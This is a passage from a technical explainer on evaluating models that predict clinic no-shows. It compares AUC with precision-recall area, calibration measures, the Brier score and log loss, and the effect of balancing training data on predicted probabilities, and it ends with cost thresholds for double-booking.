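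Saito and Rehmsmeier also compared two simulated classifiers with the same AUC, 0.8. One placed many more positives among its highest scores, and its precision-recall area was higher. The choice of measure can also change which model comes out best on real data. When they tested five programs that search for one kind of gene, on data with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, the program with the highest AUC (0.89) had a precision-recall area of 0.05, while another with an AUC of 0.77 had a precision-recall area of 0.11.

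Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, repeated the simulation with three classifiers and three base rates and again found that the AUC stayed constant while the precision-recall area changed drastically. They drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that the AUC describes the classifier, while the precision-recall area describes the classifier on one dataset with one base rate. Anyone who knows the base rate can still calculate precision from the ROC curve's coordinates, using the formula above. Subtracting the baseline from the precision-recall area, dividing by it and rescaling all failed to remove the effect of the base rate. For users who care about the top of the list, they recommend measuring the ROC area only up to a low false positive rate, such as 10%. In their simulations, this measure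 distinguished the two classifiers that had tied on AUC, and it didn't change with the base rate.

The AUC stays constant only if the scores of attenders and no-shows keep the same distributions, as Richardson and colleagues acknowledge. When they added many very easy negatives in a test, the AUC rose while the precision-recall area stayed the same. The same happens with the ten-patient list. Adding ten patients who all score below 8% and all attend raises the AUC from 0.81 to 0.92 but leaves average precision at 0.72. The model is no better at telling the original ten apart. A hospital could raise its AUC in the same way by expanding its test data to include a department where almost everyone attends.

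McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out exactly what separates the two areas. Set the threshold at each no-show's score in turn, and note the false positive rate and the share of all patients flagged. Then:

AUC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

precision-recall area = 1 − attendance rate × average of (false positive rate / share flagged)

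For the three no-shows on the list, the false positive rates are 0, 1/7 and 3/7, and the shares flagged are 10%, 30% and 60%. As before, the formulas give an AUC of 0.81 and a precision-recall area of 0.72. The only difference between them that depends on the model is that the precision-recall formula divides each false positive rate by the share flagged. That share is small near the top of the list, so a false positive there lowers the precision-recall area more than one further down, while the AUC gives both the same weight.

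The two areas therefore weight improvements differently. The list wrongly places an attender directly above a no-show twice, at ranks 2 and 3 and at ranks 5 and 6. Swapping either pair raises the AUC from 0.81 to 0.86. Swapping the upper pair raises average precision from 0.72 to 0.83, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.76. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for any such list, and conclude that the choice between the areas should depend on how people will use the model, not on how uncommon the outcome is.

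Neither average precision nor the AUC takes account of how many patients a clinic can call. If staff can call two, only the upper swap adds a no-show to their call list. If they can call five, only the lower swap does, because both patients in the upper swap were already on the list. In either case, average precision rises more for the upper swap, and the AUC rises equally for both.

McDermott and colleagues also found that if one group has a much lower base rate than another, and the model's probabilities are correct for the lower-rate group, the correction that would raise the precision-recall area most is almost always within the higher-rate group. They tested this on simulated data with base rates of 5% and 1%, repeatedly making whichever change to the ranking most raised either AUC or the precision-recall area. Choosing changes by AUC improved the ranking in both groups. Choosing them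 by precision-recall area improved it mainly in the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the experiment made it worse in the 1% group. The evidence from four real datasets was weaker. Results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, and the effect grew as the rates diverged but remained mild. The finding matters most for clinics whose patient groups have very different no-show rates and may be treated differently as a result.

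The third part of their paper traces how the claim spread. They searched more than 1.5 million papers, partly with a language model, and found 424 stating that the precision-recall area is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The most frequent citation was a 2006 paper in which Davis and Goadrich argue that precision-recall *curves* can be more informative on such data but don't recommend the *area* for comparing models. The area doesn't show the precision at a particular recall, which a reader can look up on the curve.

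Van Calster and colleagues agree, and write, "There are no grounds to call AUROC misleading" (AUROC is another name for the AUC). They argue that the precision-recall area is usually lower for uncommon outcomes because it measures something else, not because the AUC is inflated. But they add that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

Papers from 2026 still disagree on which area to use, if either. *VAE-Inf* (2026), on a method for imbalanced data, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier's view that the precision-recall area is more informative, and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to metrics, repeats the warning that the AUC can be deceptive. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on a competition to detect early abnormal growth in the oesophagus, follows McDermott and colleagues in preferring neither area in general.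 *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on a heart condition, uses average precision to choose between models, because a screening tool works from the top of a ranked list, but warns against comparing its values across datasets with different base rates. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both areas for a task where the share of false alarms among flagged cases has to stay below a limit, because neither area enforces that limit.

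Flach and Kull (2015) tried to repair the precision-recall area by using the base rate to rescale both axes. *meval* (2025), a paper on a software toolbox, gives their formula for precision "gain" as (precision − base rate) / ((1 − base rate) × precision), with the same formula for recall. Model B's precision gain is 0.78 at all four clinics in the table above, but its recall gain still varies, from 0.93 at the 10% clinic to 0.78 at the 25% clinic. *meval* also identifies a previously unreported problem in the original method of calculating the area.

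The dispute matters less for no-shows than for rare diseases. A model with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% has a precision of 51% when the base rate is 15%, but only 6% when it is 1%. The ROC curve looks the same in both cases, so the 6% would surprise someone who had seen only that curve. Reporting the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves with the base rate, as Burlea and colleagues do, avoids most of the confusion.

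### Halving every probability

Both areas depend only on the order of the patients, a limitation that matters more for overbooking. Suppose a software fault halves every probability on the ten-patient list, so that the first patient has 30% instead of 60% and the last has 4% instead of 8%. The order doesn't change, so neither do the recall, false positive rate and precision in each row. The AUC is still 0.81 and average precision 0.72. But the original probabilities add up to 3.0 expected absences, which is the number of patients who stayed away, and the halved ones add up to 1.5.

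Van Calster and colleagues give a more extreme example, from a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, even a woman at extremely high risk would appear not to need advanced surgery, yet neither area would change.

The dental study contains a milder case from real appointments. Burlea and colleagues adjusted their model's probabilities on two months of data, using a method that keeps patients in the same order, and tested them on the next two months. The average predicted chance of a no-show was 38.1%, but patients missed 43.8% of the appointments. Over the 31,426 test appointments, the predictions add up to nearly 1,800 fewer absences than there were, a shortfall that the AUC of 0.69 does not show.

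A receptionist with time for three calls would ring the same three patients from either list. Weighting each probability by the length of the appointment wouldn't change this, since every product would halve. A scheduler using the halved list would book too few extra patients, as with the Epic scores in the endoscopy data. A model's ranking is therefore enough for choosing whom to call, but not for deciding how many extra patients to book, however high the model's AUC or average precision.

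### What a limited number of calls can reach

If a clinic knows how many calls its staff can make, it can count how many no-shows, or how much missed time, those calls would have reached in past data, so it doesn't need an area under a curve. Two studies from 2026 report their results as counts of this kind.

The dental clinic in Riyadh had an unusually high no-show rate, 42.7% over the whole year. When staff could contact 10% of the test appointments, or 3,143, ranking them by probability of no-show alone reached 2,162 no-shows, a precision of 69%, and covered 15.88% of the missed minutes. Weighting the ranking by appointment duration reached 1,869 no-shows, a precision of 59%, but covered 23.04% of the missed minutes. The probability ranking is better if the clinic wants to reach as many absentees as possible, and the weighted ranking is better if it wants to protect as much of the dentists'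 time as possible.

Burlea and colleagues also tried ranking appointments by duration alone. Patients missed 44.3% of the appointments on that list, almost exactly the base rate, so duration barely predicted which appointments would be missed. Yet the list covered 18.49% of the missed minutes, more than the probability ranking did. The gap widened when they tested the model on dentists whose appointments it had not been trained on. Duration alone then covered 19.76% of the missed minutes, compared with 12.17% for probability alone and 22.24% for the two combined. A clinic using AUC to choose between probability and duration would have picked probability, even though it covered less of the missed time.

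The weighted ranking did better at every staffing level tested, from 12.84% against 8.18% when staff could contact 5% of appointments to 51.69% against 44.36% when they could contact 30%. Extra contacts covered fewer missed minutes as the list grew. The first 5% of appointments on the weighted list averaged 41 missed minutes per contact, while those added between 20% and 30% averaged 20. Figures like these could help a clinic decide how long to make its call list if it also knew how often a call leads to a used appointment, but the study has no data on that.

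The arthroplasty clinic's no-show rate was only 6.9%. The researchers tested several models on 17,614 patients, using each patient's most recent appointment. For the four main models, the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk included about 60% of the no-shows. Predicting that everyone in the best model's top 20% would miss their appointment would be about 81% accurate, so by accuracy it would look worse than predicting that everyone will come, which would be 93% accurate.

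The arthroplasty model caught 60% of no-shows and the dental model caught 16%, but this doesn't show that the arthroplasty model is four times as good. Part of the difference comes from the length of the lists, since calling patients at random would reach 20% of no-shows at the arthroplasty clinic and 10% at the dental clinic. The base rate also limits how many no-shows a list can include. At the dental clinic, 43.8% of patients stayed away and staff could contact only 10%, so even a perfect list would have included no more than 23% of the no-shows. At the arthroplasty clinic, a perfect list of 20% of patients would have included all of them. It is fairer to compare how much more common no-shows were on the list than among all patients. They were 1.6 times as common at the dental clinic and 2.9 times at the arthroplasty clinic. This ratio also depends on the length of the list and the base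 rate, and at the dental clinic it could not have exceeded 2.3.

The arthroplasty researchers then trained their models on appointments up to the end of 2023 and tested them on appointments from January 2024 to May 2025, when the no-show rate was lower, at 5.1%. The top 20% still contained about 60% of the no-shows, but the predicted probabilities no longer matched the actual outcomes. The researchers attributed this mismatch to the fall in the no-show rate.

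This list also relies on information that arrives late. One of its strongest predictors was whether the patient had confirmed the appointment, and patients who confirmed typically did so about four days beforehand. The researchers describe the result as a day-before prediction, which is early enough for a reminder call. A clinic that fills its extra slots weeks ahead would not have the confirmations yet and would probably get a weaker ranking.

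Precision on the arthroplasty list was 20%, so staff would have to ring about five flagged patients to reach one who would not attend. That may well be worth five short calls, but double-booking the same five slots would fill about one empty slot and leave the other four with two patients each.

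## How can we tell whether the predicted probabilities are right?

If 20 patients each have a 15% chance of missing their appointment, a scheduler who adds up these probabilities expects three absences. When absences are linked, as when a bus strike keeps several patients at home, their number varies more from session to session, but the average is still three. Errors in the predicted probabilities, however, can make the total wrong too. If every prediction is five percentage points too high, the scheduler expects four absences instead of three, and a clinic that books one extra patient per expected absence books one too many in every session.

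Analysts check predicted probabilities by comparing them with outcomes over many bookings. One outcome isn't enough, because a patient with a 30% risk of missing an appointment could either come or stay away. A model is well calibrated if patients miss about 30 of every 100 appointments to which it assigns a 30% risk, and likewise for its other probabilities.

### The average, the slope and the curve

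Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) rank calibration checks by strictness in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* explains that a model that passes a strict check also passes all the weaker ones.

The weakest check compares the average predicted probability with the base rate. Model B passes because its probabilities of 45% and 7.5% average 15% over all its appointments, which matches the base rate. The halved probabilities on the ten-patient list fail because they average 15%, but 30% of the patients missed their appointments.

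A model can pass this check and still be wrong about every patient. Suppose that a model gives half of a clinic's patients a 5% risk and the other half 25%, when the true rates are 10% and 20%:

| | Predicted risk | Actual rate | Expected absences among 20 | Actual average among 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk half | 5% | 10% | 1 | 2 |
| High-risk half | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 |
| Even mixture | 15% | 15% | 3 | 3 |

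The predictions are too extreme. In a session with equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk patients, the errors cancel. But the clinic will expect too many absences in a session of mostly high-risk patients and too few in a session of mostly low-risk patients.

The calibration slope detects this. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is zero at 50% and negative below that. The analyst fits a logistic regression to the actual outcomes, with the predicted log-odds as the only input:

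log-odds of a no-show = a + b × predicted log-odds

The slope, b, should be 1. In the example, the predicted log-odds are −2.94 and −1.10, a difference of 1.85. The actual rates correspond to −2.20 and −1.39, a difference of only 0.81, so the slope is 0.81 / 1.85, or 0.44. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close together, and a slope below 1 means they are too spread out, often because the model fits chance patterns in its training data. Epic's no-show model had a slope of 0.41 in the test by Agovi and colleagues, even though its predicted absences came to 99% of the actual number.

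Analysts usually report the slope with a calibration intercept. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) defines this intercept as the value of a when b is fixed at 1. It should be zero, and a negative value means the probabilities are too high on average. In the example, the intercept is zero because the average probability is right.

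A straight line can also hide errors. For example, three equally large groups might have predicted risks of 10%, 20% and 36% but miss 14%, 12% and 40% of their appointments. Predictions and outcomes both average 22%, and the slope is exactly 1 because the errors at the two ends balance the error in the middle. But for 20 patients from the middle group, the clinic would expect four absences and see 2.4 on average.

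Analysts look for errors like these with a calibration curve, which plots the actual no-show rate against the predicted probability. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. Analysts can sort the bookings by predicted risk, divide them into tenths and plot one point for each tenth, or they can fit a smooth curve through the individual outcomes. *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows* plots tenths for one of its best models. The actual rates were close to the predictions throughout, with a slope of 0.98 and an intercept of −0.06. The plot stops at about 30% because the model gave nobody a higher risk.

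The strictest standard would require the right probability for every combination of patient characteristics. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues say in their title that this happens "only in utopia". A clinic can still check the groups it tends to book together. If patients with a predicted risk of 15% miss 15% of their appointments on average, but the new patients among them miss more, a session reserved for new patients will have more absences than the scheduler expects. The clinic could also test the session totals by taking all past sessions with about three expected absences and counting how many patients stayed away.

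### Calibration error in bins

Researchers often reduce the curve to a single number, the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and measure how far the average prediction in each bin is from the actual rate. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, gives the usual formula, which in words is:

calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of bookings in the bin) × |actual rate − average predicted probability|

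For the clinic with predictions of 5% and 25%, each group's prediction is off by five percentage points, so the calibration error with ten equally wide bins is 0.05. With only two bins, 0–50% and 50–100%, both groups fall into the lower one. The average prediction and the actual rate in that bin are both 15%, so the calibration error is zero.

Narrow bins can make a perfectly calibrated model appear miscalibrated on a small test set, because each bin holds few bookings. If a bin contains 20 bookings with a true no-show risk of 15%, the observed rate will differ from 15% by about six points on average through chance alone. With 2,000 bookings, the average difference is 0.6 points. The formula ignores the direction of each difference, so chance errors add up across bins instead of cancelling.

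The choice of bins can change which of two models looks better. Liu compared an untreated model with one trained on artificially balanced data and then recalibrated. With ten equally wide bins, both had an error of 0.032. The untreated model had a lower error with fifteen bins (0.035 against 0.042) and when every bin held the same number of cases (0.031 against 0.037). Liu writes that the models ranked in the same order under all the binning methods, with the recalibrated one best, but these figures don't support that. The large differences in the same test did remain under every choice of bins.

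In the dental study, Burlea and colleagues used Platt scaling to reduce the calibration error from 0.147 to 0.057. This method converts a model's raw scores into probabilities by fitting a logistic regression to recent outcomes. The remaining error matches the gap between the model's average prediction and the actual no-show rate. The two can be equal only if the errors in the bins all point the same way, so the adjusted predictions must have been too low at nearly every level of risk.

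### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss need no bins, because they compare each prediction directly with its outcome. Write q for the predicted probability of a no-show, and y for the outcome, 1 if the patient stays away and 0 if the patient comes. Miguel-Medina, Góngora Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a study of deaths after heart surgery, give the formulas:

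Brier score = average of (q − y)²

log loss = −average of [y × ln(q) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − q)]

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. A patient with a predicted no-show risk of 15% adds 0.02 to the Brier total if they come and 0.72 if they don't. The corresponding log losses are 0.16 and 1.90.

Neither score can be improved, on average, by stating a probability other than the true one. If the true probability is p and the model states q, the expected Brier score is:

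p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the prediction, and the second is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The average absolute difference between q and y is not proper, because its expected value, p + q(1 − 2p), is lowest at q = 0 whenever p is below 50%. A clinic that judged models by this measure would therefore favour a prediction that everyone will come, as it would with accuracy.

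Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a patient with a predicted no-show probability of 1% misses the appointment, the Brier score for that booking is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. If the prediction was 0.1%, the Brier score is still below 1, but the log loss is 6.9. At 0%, the log loss is infinite. The simple method at St. Thomas would predict 0% for anyone who had kept their only previous appointment, so its log loss would become infinite the first time such a patient missed one.

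If bookings fall into groups that share the same prediction, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + base rate × (1 − base rate)

The calibration term is the average of (predicted probability − actual rate in the group)², and it is zero for a calibrated model. Resolution is the average of (actual rate in the group − base rate)². It measures how well the model separates patients whose risks differ, and higher resolution lowers the score. The last part depends only on how common no-shows are.

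The split gives these figures for the example clinic, where the base rate is 15%. The last column adds up the predictions for an average session of 20 patients, in which three stay away:

| Predictions | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score | Expected absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for everyone | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.1500 | 0 |
| 15% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.1275 | 3 |
| Model B (45% and 7.5%) | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1050 | 3 |
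| Model B, every probability halved | 0.0113 | 0.0225 | 0.1163 | 1.5 |

Giving every patient a 15% chance of not showing up is perfectly calibrated and requires no knowledge of the patients. It predicts three no-shows for every session, which is right on average but wrong for a session made up entirely of high-risk or low-risk patients. To vary its extra bookings from one session to the next, a clinic needs calibrated predictions that also have resolution, meaning that they separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

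The halved version of Model B predicts only half of the absences, but it still has a better Brier score than predicting 15% for everyone because its resolution more than makes up for its poor calibration. A clinic that chose between the two by Brier score alone would pick the predictions with the wrong total. If it also has the calibration results, it can see that the halved probabilities are all too low and double them.

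### The Brier score has a trivial baseline too

If every patient gets the base rate as a prediction, the calibration term and the resolution are both zero, and the Brier score is:

base rate × (1 − base rate)

For the example clinic, this is 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.1275. The baseline falls as no-shows become less common, to 0.09 at a base rate of 10% and 0.01 at 1%. A Brier score may therefore be low only because no-shows are rare.

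*External validation of EPIC's Risk of Unplanned Readmission model* (2021), a test of three tools that predict which patients will return to hospital, describes 0.25 as the score of an uninformative model. That is true only when half of all patients have the outcome. The three tools scored between 0.047 and 0.049, far better than 0.25, but in a hospital that readmitted about 5% of its patients, giving every patient a 5% probability would score the same.

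The Brier skill score corrects for the baseline:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (base rate × (1 − base rate))

The Brier skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for a constant prediction at the base rate, and negative for anything worse than that constant. Model B's score is 1 − 0.1050 / 0.1275, or 0.18, while predicting 0% for everyone scores −0.18.

The correction greatly changes how the two no-show studies compare. The best arthroplasty models had Brier scores of 0.056 to 0.057, and the adjusted dental model had 0.224, four times as high. But only 6.9% of the arthroplasty patients missed their appointments, so the baseline was 0.064 and the skill scores were between 0.10 and 0.12. The dental test data had a no-show rate of 43.8% and a baseline of 0.246, so the dental model's skill score was 0.09, only slightly lower.

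Before Platt scaling, the dental model's Brier score was 0.243 and its log loss was 0.685. Predicting 43.8% for every patient would have given 0.246 and 0.685, so the model's unscaled probabilities were hardly better on either measure. They still ranked the patients exactly as the scaled probabilities did.

Skill scores around 0.1 are not necessarily poor, because the records only partly predict who will miss an appointment. A skill of 1 would require predicting 0% or 100% for every patient and being right every time. Model B scores only 0.18, even though its probability for each group is right.

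### What balancing the training data does

Because no-shows are scarce, many researchers change the training data so that both outcomes are equally common. Suppose a clinic trains a model on 1,000 past bookings, with 150 no-shows and 850 attenders. Random undersampling keeps all the no-shows and a random 150 of the attenders. Random oversampling keeps everyone and copies no-shows at random until there are 850 of them.

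A third method, SMOTE, creates artificial no-shows. It takes a real one, picks one of the five most similar no-shows, and places a new case at a random point on the line between the two. For example, it might combine a 30-year-old who booked 10 days ahead with a 40-year-old who booked 20 days ahead to create a 33-year-old who booked 13 days ahead. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 34,000 works had cited the paper that introduced SMOTE by November 2026.

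Balancing the training data keeps a model from flagging nobody, but it does so by raising the predicted probabilities. Suppose a group of 1,000 patients each have a true no-show risk of 15%, so that 150 stay away. If undersampling removes attenders until the two outcomes are equally common in the clinic's data as a whole, it keeps 150 / 850, or 17.6%, of the attenders. This leaves 150 no-shows and about 150 attenders in the group. Half of these patients are no-shows in the model's training data, so it will predict a 50% risk for new patients whose true risk is 15%.

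The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let p be the true probability for some type of patient, and s the share of attenders that undersampling keeps. The odds of a no-show, p / (1 − p), become p / (s × (1 − p)), because only the attenders have become fewer. The reported odds are therefore the true odds divided by s. Full balancing requires s to be base rate / (1 − base rate), so:

true odds = reported odds × base rate / (1 − base rate)

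A reported probability of 50% is equivalent to odds of 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.15 / 0.85 gives 0.176, which converts back to a probability of 0.176 / 1.176, or 15%. The same formula applies to oversampling because it changes the ratio between the two outcomes by the same factor.

| True risk | Reported after balancing | True absences among 20 | Apparent absences among 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
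| 5% | 23% | 1 | 4.6 |
| 15% | 50% | 3 | 10 |
| 30% | 71% | 6 | 14.2 |
| 45% | 82% | 9 | 16.5 |

In a session of 20 patients with a 15% no-show rate, about three patients would be expected to miss their appointments. If the predicted probabilities add up to ten instead, a scheduler who trusted that total would badly overfill the session.

Balancing would raise Model B's predicted probabilities from 45% and 7.5% to 82% and 31%. The AUC would not change, because the patients would stay in the same order. A threshold of 50% would then flag the 200 high-risk appointments, but lowering the threshold on the original predictions would flag the same appointments without changing the probabilities. The balanced version's Brier score would be 0.179, a skill of −0.40, which is worse than predicting 0% for everyone.

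### Experiments with and without balancing

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested this with logistic regression. They simulated 24 situations that varied in the number of training cases (2,500 or 5,000), the number of predictors (between 3 and 24) and how often the outcome occurred (30%, 10% or 1% of cases). In each situation, they generated 2,000 training sets and built models on the original data and on versions balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. They tested every model on 100,000 new, unbalanced cases.

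Models trained on the original data had median calibration intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03, close to the ideal of zero. After balancing, the medians were −0.7 or lower when the outcome occurred in 30% of cases, −2.1 or lower at 10%, and −4.5 or lower at 1%. The odds formula gives intercepts of about −0.85, −2.2 and −4.6, so the observed errors are roughly what balancing should cause. SMOTE, and oversampling to a lesser extent, also made the probabilities too extreme.

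Balancing did not improve ranking. The median AUC was never higher after balancing than on the original data, and undersampling often lowered it. If 1% of 2,500 cases have the outcome, undersampling leaves about 25 cases with it and 25 without, and a model may have to estimate the effects of 24 predictors from these.

The same researchers then used records of 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. Every model had an AUC of about 0.79 or 0.80. The calibration intercept was close to zero without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it, an error large enough to turn a true risk of 20% into a predicted risk of nearly 50%. At a threshold of 50%, the original model found only 31% of the cancers. Balancing raised that to about 70%, but lowering the original model's threshold to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, achieved the same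 with similar specificity.

Logistic regression is a simple method, so the result might not apply to more flexible ones. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) repeats the test with six algorithms, including random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees. At an outcome rate of 20%, typical of no-shows, four of the six were well calibrated on the original data. The other two, which balance the data internally, overestimated the risk even without any added balancing. Almost every form of balancing led to overestimates. The exception was a random forest with oversampling, perhaps because fully grown trees can isolate the copied cases without changing their predictions for anyone else.

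The four well-calibrated models had Brier scores of 0.12. After undersampling, all but one model scored 0.20. Carriero and colleagues compare this with 0.19, the score in their data for predicting zero risk for everyone. Predicting a 20% risk for everyone would have been a harder baseline to beat, with a score of 0.16.

Their results on ranking were more mixed than those for logistic regression. When the outcome occurred in only 2% of cases, balancing raised the AUC of random forests and support vector machines but lowered that of XGBoost. So balancing can help some algorithms rank patients, but the benefit was clearest at an outcome rate far below most clinics' no-show rates.

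In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained published medical models on ten real-world datasets covering 605,842 people, with and without balancing. Depending on the balancing method, the median change in AUC was between −0.002 and −0.01, while the Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080. In one dataset, a survey of 253,680 US adults, 13.9% reported having diabetes, which is close to the example clinic's base rate. A neural network trained on the original data had a Brier score of 0.098, better than the 0.120 from predicting the base rate for everyone. After balancing, it scored between 0.160 and 0.183, worse than that constant prediction. Undersampling gave an intercept of −1.83, almost exactly the −1.82 that the odds formula gives.

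Liu found that some methods did much less harm. Across five public datasets and two kinds of tree ensemble, SMOTE raised the calibration error only from 0.052 to 0.061, while undersampling raised it to 0.186. The worst result, 0.395, came from undersampling a dataset in which only 1.4% of cases had the outcome. Liu attributes this mainly to undersampling leaving only about 50 training cases, because another sample of that size did equally badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of sample size from that of balancing.

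Balancing may remain popular partly because its developers rarely look at probabilities. Intharah and colleagues examined 71 experimental studies of SMOTE and related methods and found none that reported a measure of calibration. In their own benchmark, SMOTE worsened the Brier score in 470 of 636 comparisons. It improved the G-mean, which combines recall and specificity at a fixed threshold, in 83.5% of comparisons, but a model with an adjusted threshold did better still. With TabPFN-3.5, a recent model trained in advance on artificial datasets, SMOTE worsened both the ranking of cases and the Brier score.

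Researchers who examine probabilities can still choose a misleading test. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues criticise a 2014 paper in which Wallace and Dahabreh calculated the Brier score for the rare outcome alone and concluded that undersampling had improved the estimates. Among patients who all missed their appointments, a higher predicted risk of a no-show always gives a better score. Raising every prediction from 15% to 50% would improve their Brier score from 0.72 to 0.25, even if it made the estimates for everyone else worse.

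### Getting the right probabilities back

If a clinic already has a model trained on balanced data, it can correct each prediction with the odds formula. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (2024), Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues derive such a correction for undersampling and oversampling. In simulations and on data from a large stroke trial, the corrected models were generally much better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and ranked patients equally well.

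The formula is less reliable after SMOTE. In Liu's tests, it raised the calibration error slightly, from 0.090 to 0.096, and on one dataset from 0.035 to 0.082. According to Liu, this is because SMOTE changes what the typical positive case looks like as well as how many there are, so the odds no longer shift by a fixed factor. The formula may also have pushed these models' probabilities too low, because it assumes a large rise, and the small original error suggests that SMOTE had barely raised them.

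The alternative is to recalibrate the probabilities on data not used to train the model. Platt scaling adjusts the level and the spread of the probabilities. Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits any pattern in which a higher score never means a lower probability. Both reduced the calibration error of Liu's SMOTE models to 0.025 or less, compared with 0.052 for the untreated models. But Liu did not recalibrate the untreated models, so the comparison does not show that SMOTE helped. SMOTE's slight improvement in AUC, from 0.850 to 0.867, also disappeared after recalibration, partly because recalibration used 30% of the training data.

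Carriero and colleagues report that recalibration did not always correct the predicted probabilities, but they adjusted only the intercept. This corrected the average prediction but not the slope, so predictions that were too extreme stayed too extreme. *Using Platt’s Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* (2025) warns that Platt scaling, a popular method, also has limits when used to recalibrate after undersampling.

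Class weighting can also inflate the predicted probabilities. It leaves the data alone but makes errors on the rare outcome count for more during training, which can have the same effect as copying those cases. Miguel-Medina and colleagues gave deaths and survivors equal total weight in a dataset of 325 heart patients, 8% of whom died. Their best model had an AUC of 0.968, but its Brier score was 0.058 against a baseline of 0.074, a skill of only 0.21. Inflated probabilities are a likely reason the skill was so low despite the strong ranking, although the study includes only about 26 deaths. The arthroplasty researchers also used class weights but recalibrated afterwards with isotonic regression, and their calibration slope of 0.98 suggests that this worked.

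A recalibrated model can still go out of date. In the two months after its adjustment, the dental model's predictions were almost six percentage points too low on average. When only the no-show rate has changed, the odds formula can be used again to correct the predictions, with the old rate in place of the balanced 50%. The arthroplasty clinic's rate fell from 7.5% in the training years to 5.1% in the later test. Multiplying the odds by (0.051 / 0.949) / (0.075 / 0.925), or 0.66, would lower a predicted 15% to 10.5%. This assumes that the same kinds of patients miss appointments as before, which the clinic can check only by comparing the new predictions with later attendance.

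## How high must a no-show probability be to justify double-booking a slot?

Suppose a clinic has calibrated probabilities and is considering a single slot, held by a patient who will stay away with probability p. It can give the same slot to a second patient, who is certain to come. The clinic gains G if the first patient stays away and loses L if the first patient comes. Double-booking pays on average when:

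p × G > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as:

p > L / (L + G)

With G = 100 and L = 150, the threshold is 150 / 250, or 60%. At 60%, the expected gain and loss from double-booking are both 60, so the clinic has no reason to prefer either double-booking or leaving the slot as it is. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) derives the same rule for doctors deciding whether to treat someone who may have a disease. Only the ratio of L to G matters, so a clinic with G = 20 and L = 30 has the same threshold.

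The threshold stays the same even if the second patient might not come. If they come with probability q, regardless of whether the first patient comes, the expected gain and expected loss from double-booking are both multiplied by q.

When L equals G, the threshold is 50%, the same threshold that accuracy implies. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, call accuracy "an unrealistic special case". They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no predictions reported accuracy.

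### What Model B's flags are worth

The 200 appointments that Model B flags have a true no-show risk of 45%, which is 15 points below the threshold when L = 150. Double-booking them loses 37.5 per appointment on average, or 7,500 in total.

If L were 50, the threshold would be 33%, and double-booking on the same 200 flags would gain 90 × 100 − 110 × 50, or 3,500. The break-even value of L is about 82. Accuracy, F1 and AUC are the same in both cases because the model and the patients are the same.

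A clinic with L = 150 that applies the rule to Model B's probabilities will double-book nobody and avoid the loss, but only if those probabilities are right. The version of Model B trained on balanced data gives the high-risk group a probability of 82%, so a scheduler with a 60% threshold would double-book all 200 slots and lose the 7,500. The version with halved probabilities gives 22.5%, so a scheduler with L = 50 and a 33% threshold would double-book none and miss the 3,500 gain.

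The rule applies to each patient, not to the average of a flagged group. Suppose a different model flags 100 patients, half with an 80% risk of not showing up and half with a 50% risk. Its precision is 65%, above the 60% threshold, and double-booking all of them earns 6,500 − 5,250, or 1,250. Double-booking only the 80% patients would earn 2,500, because double-booking the 50% patients loses 1,250.

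Some health systems also cap the number of extra patients. *Development of an evidence-based model for predicting patient, provider, and appointment factors* describes a model used by a rural US health system. Each weekday, the model scores every outpatient appointment in the next two weeks, marks those above a cut-off as at risk, and recommends at most two overbooked slots per provider per day. Ranking helps a scheduler pick the slots most likely to stand empty under such a cap, but a slot below the cost threshold is a bad choice even when the cap leaves room for it.

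### Peirce's average profit

The calculation for Model B's flags is an old one. Peirce's 1884 paper on tornado forecasts, best known for the measure that equals recall plus specificity minus one, also has a formula for profit. In the letters used here:

average profit = (TP × G − FP × L) / number of predictions

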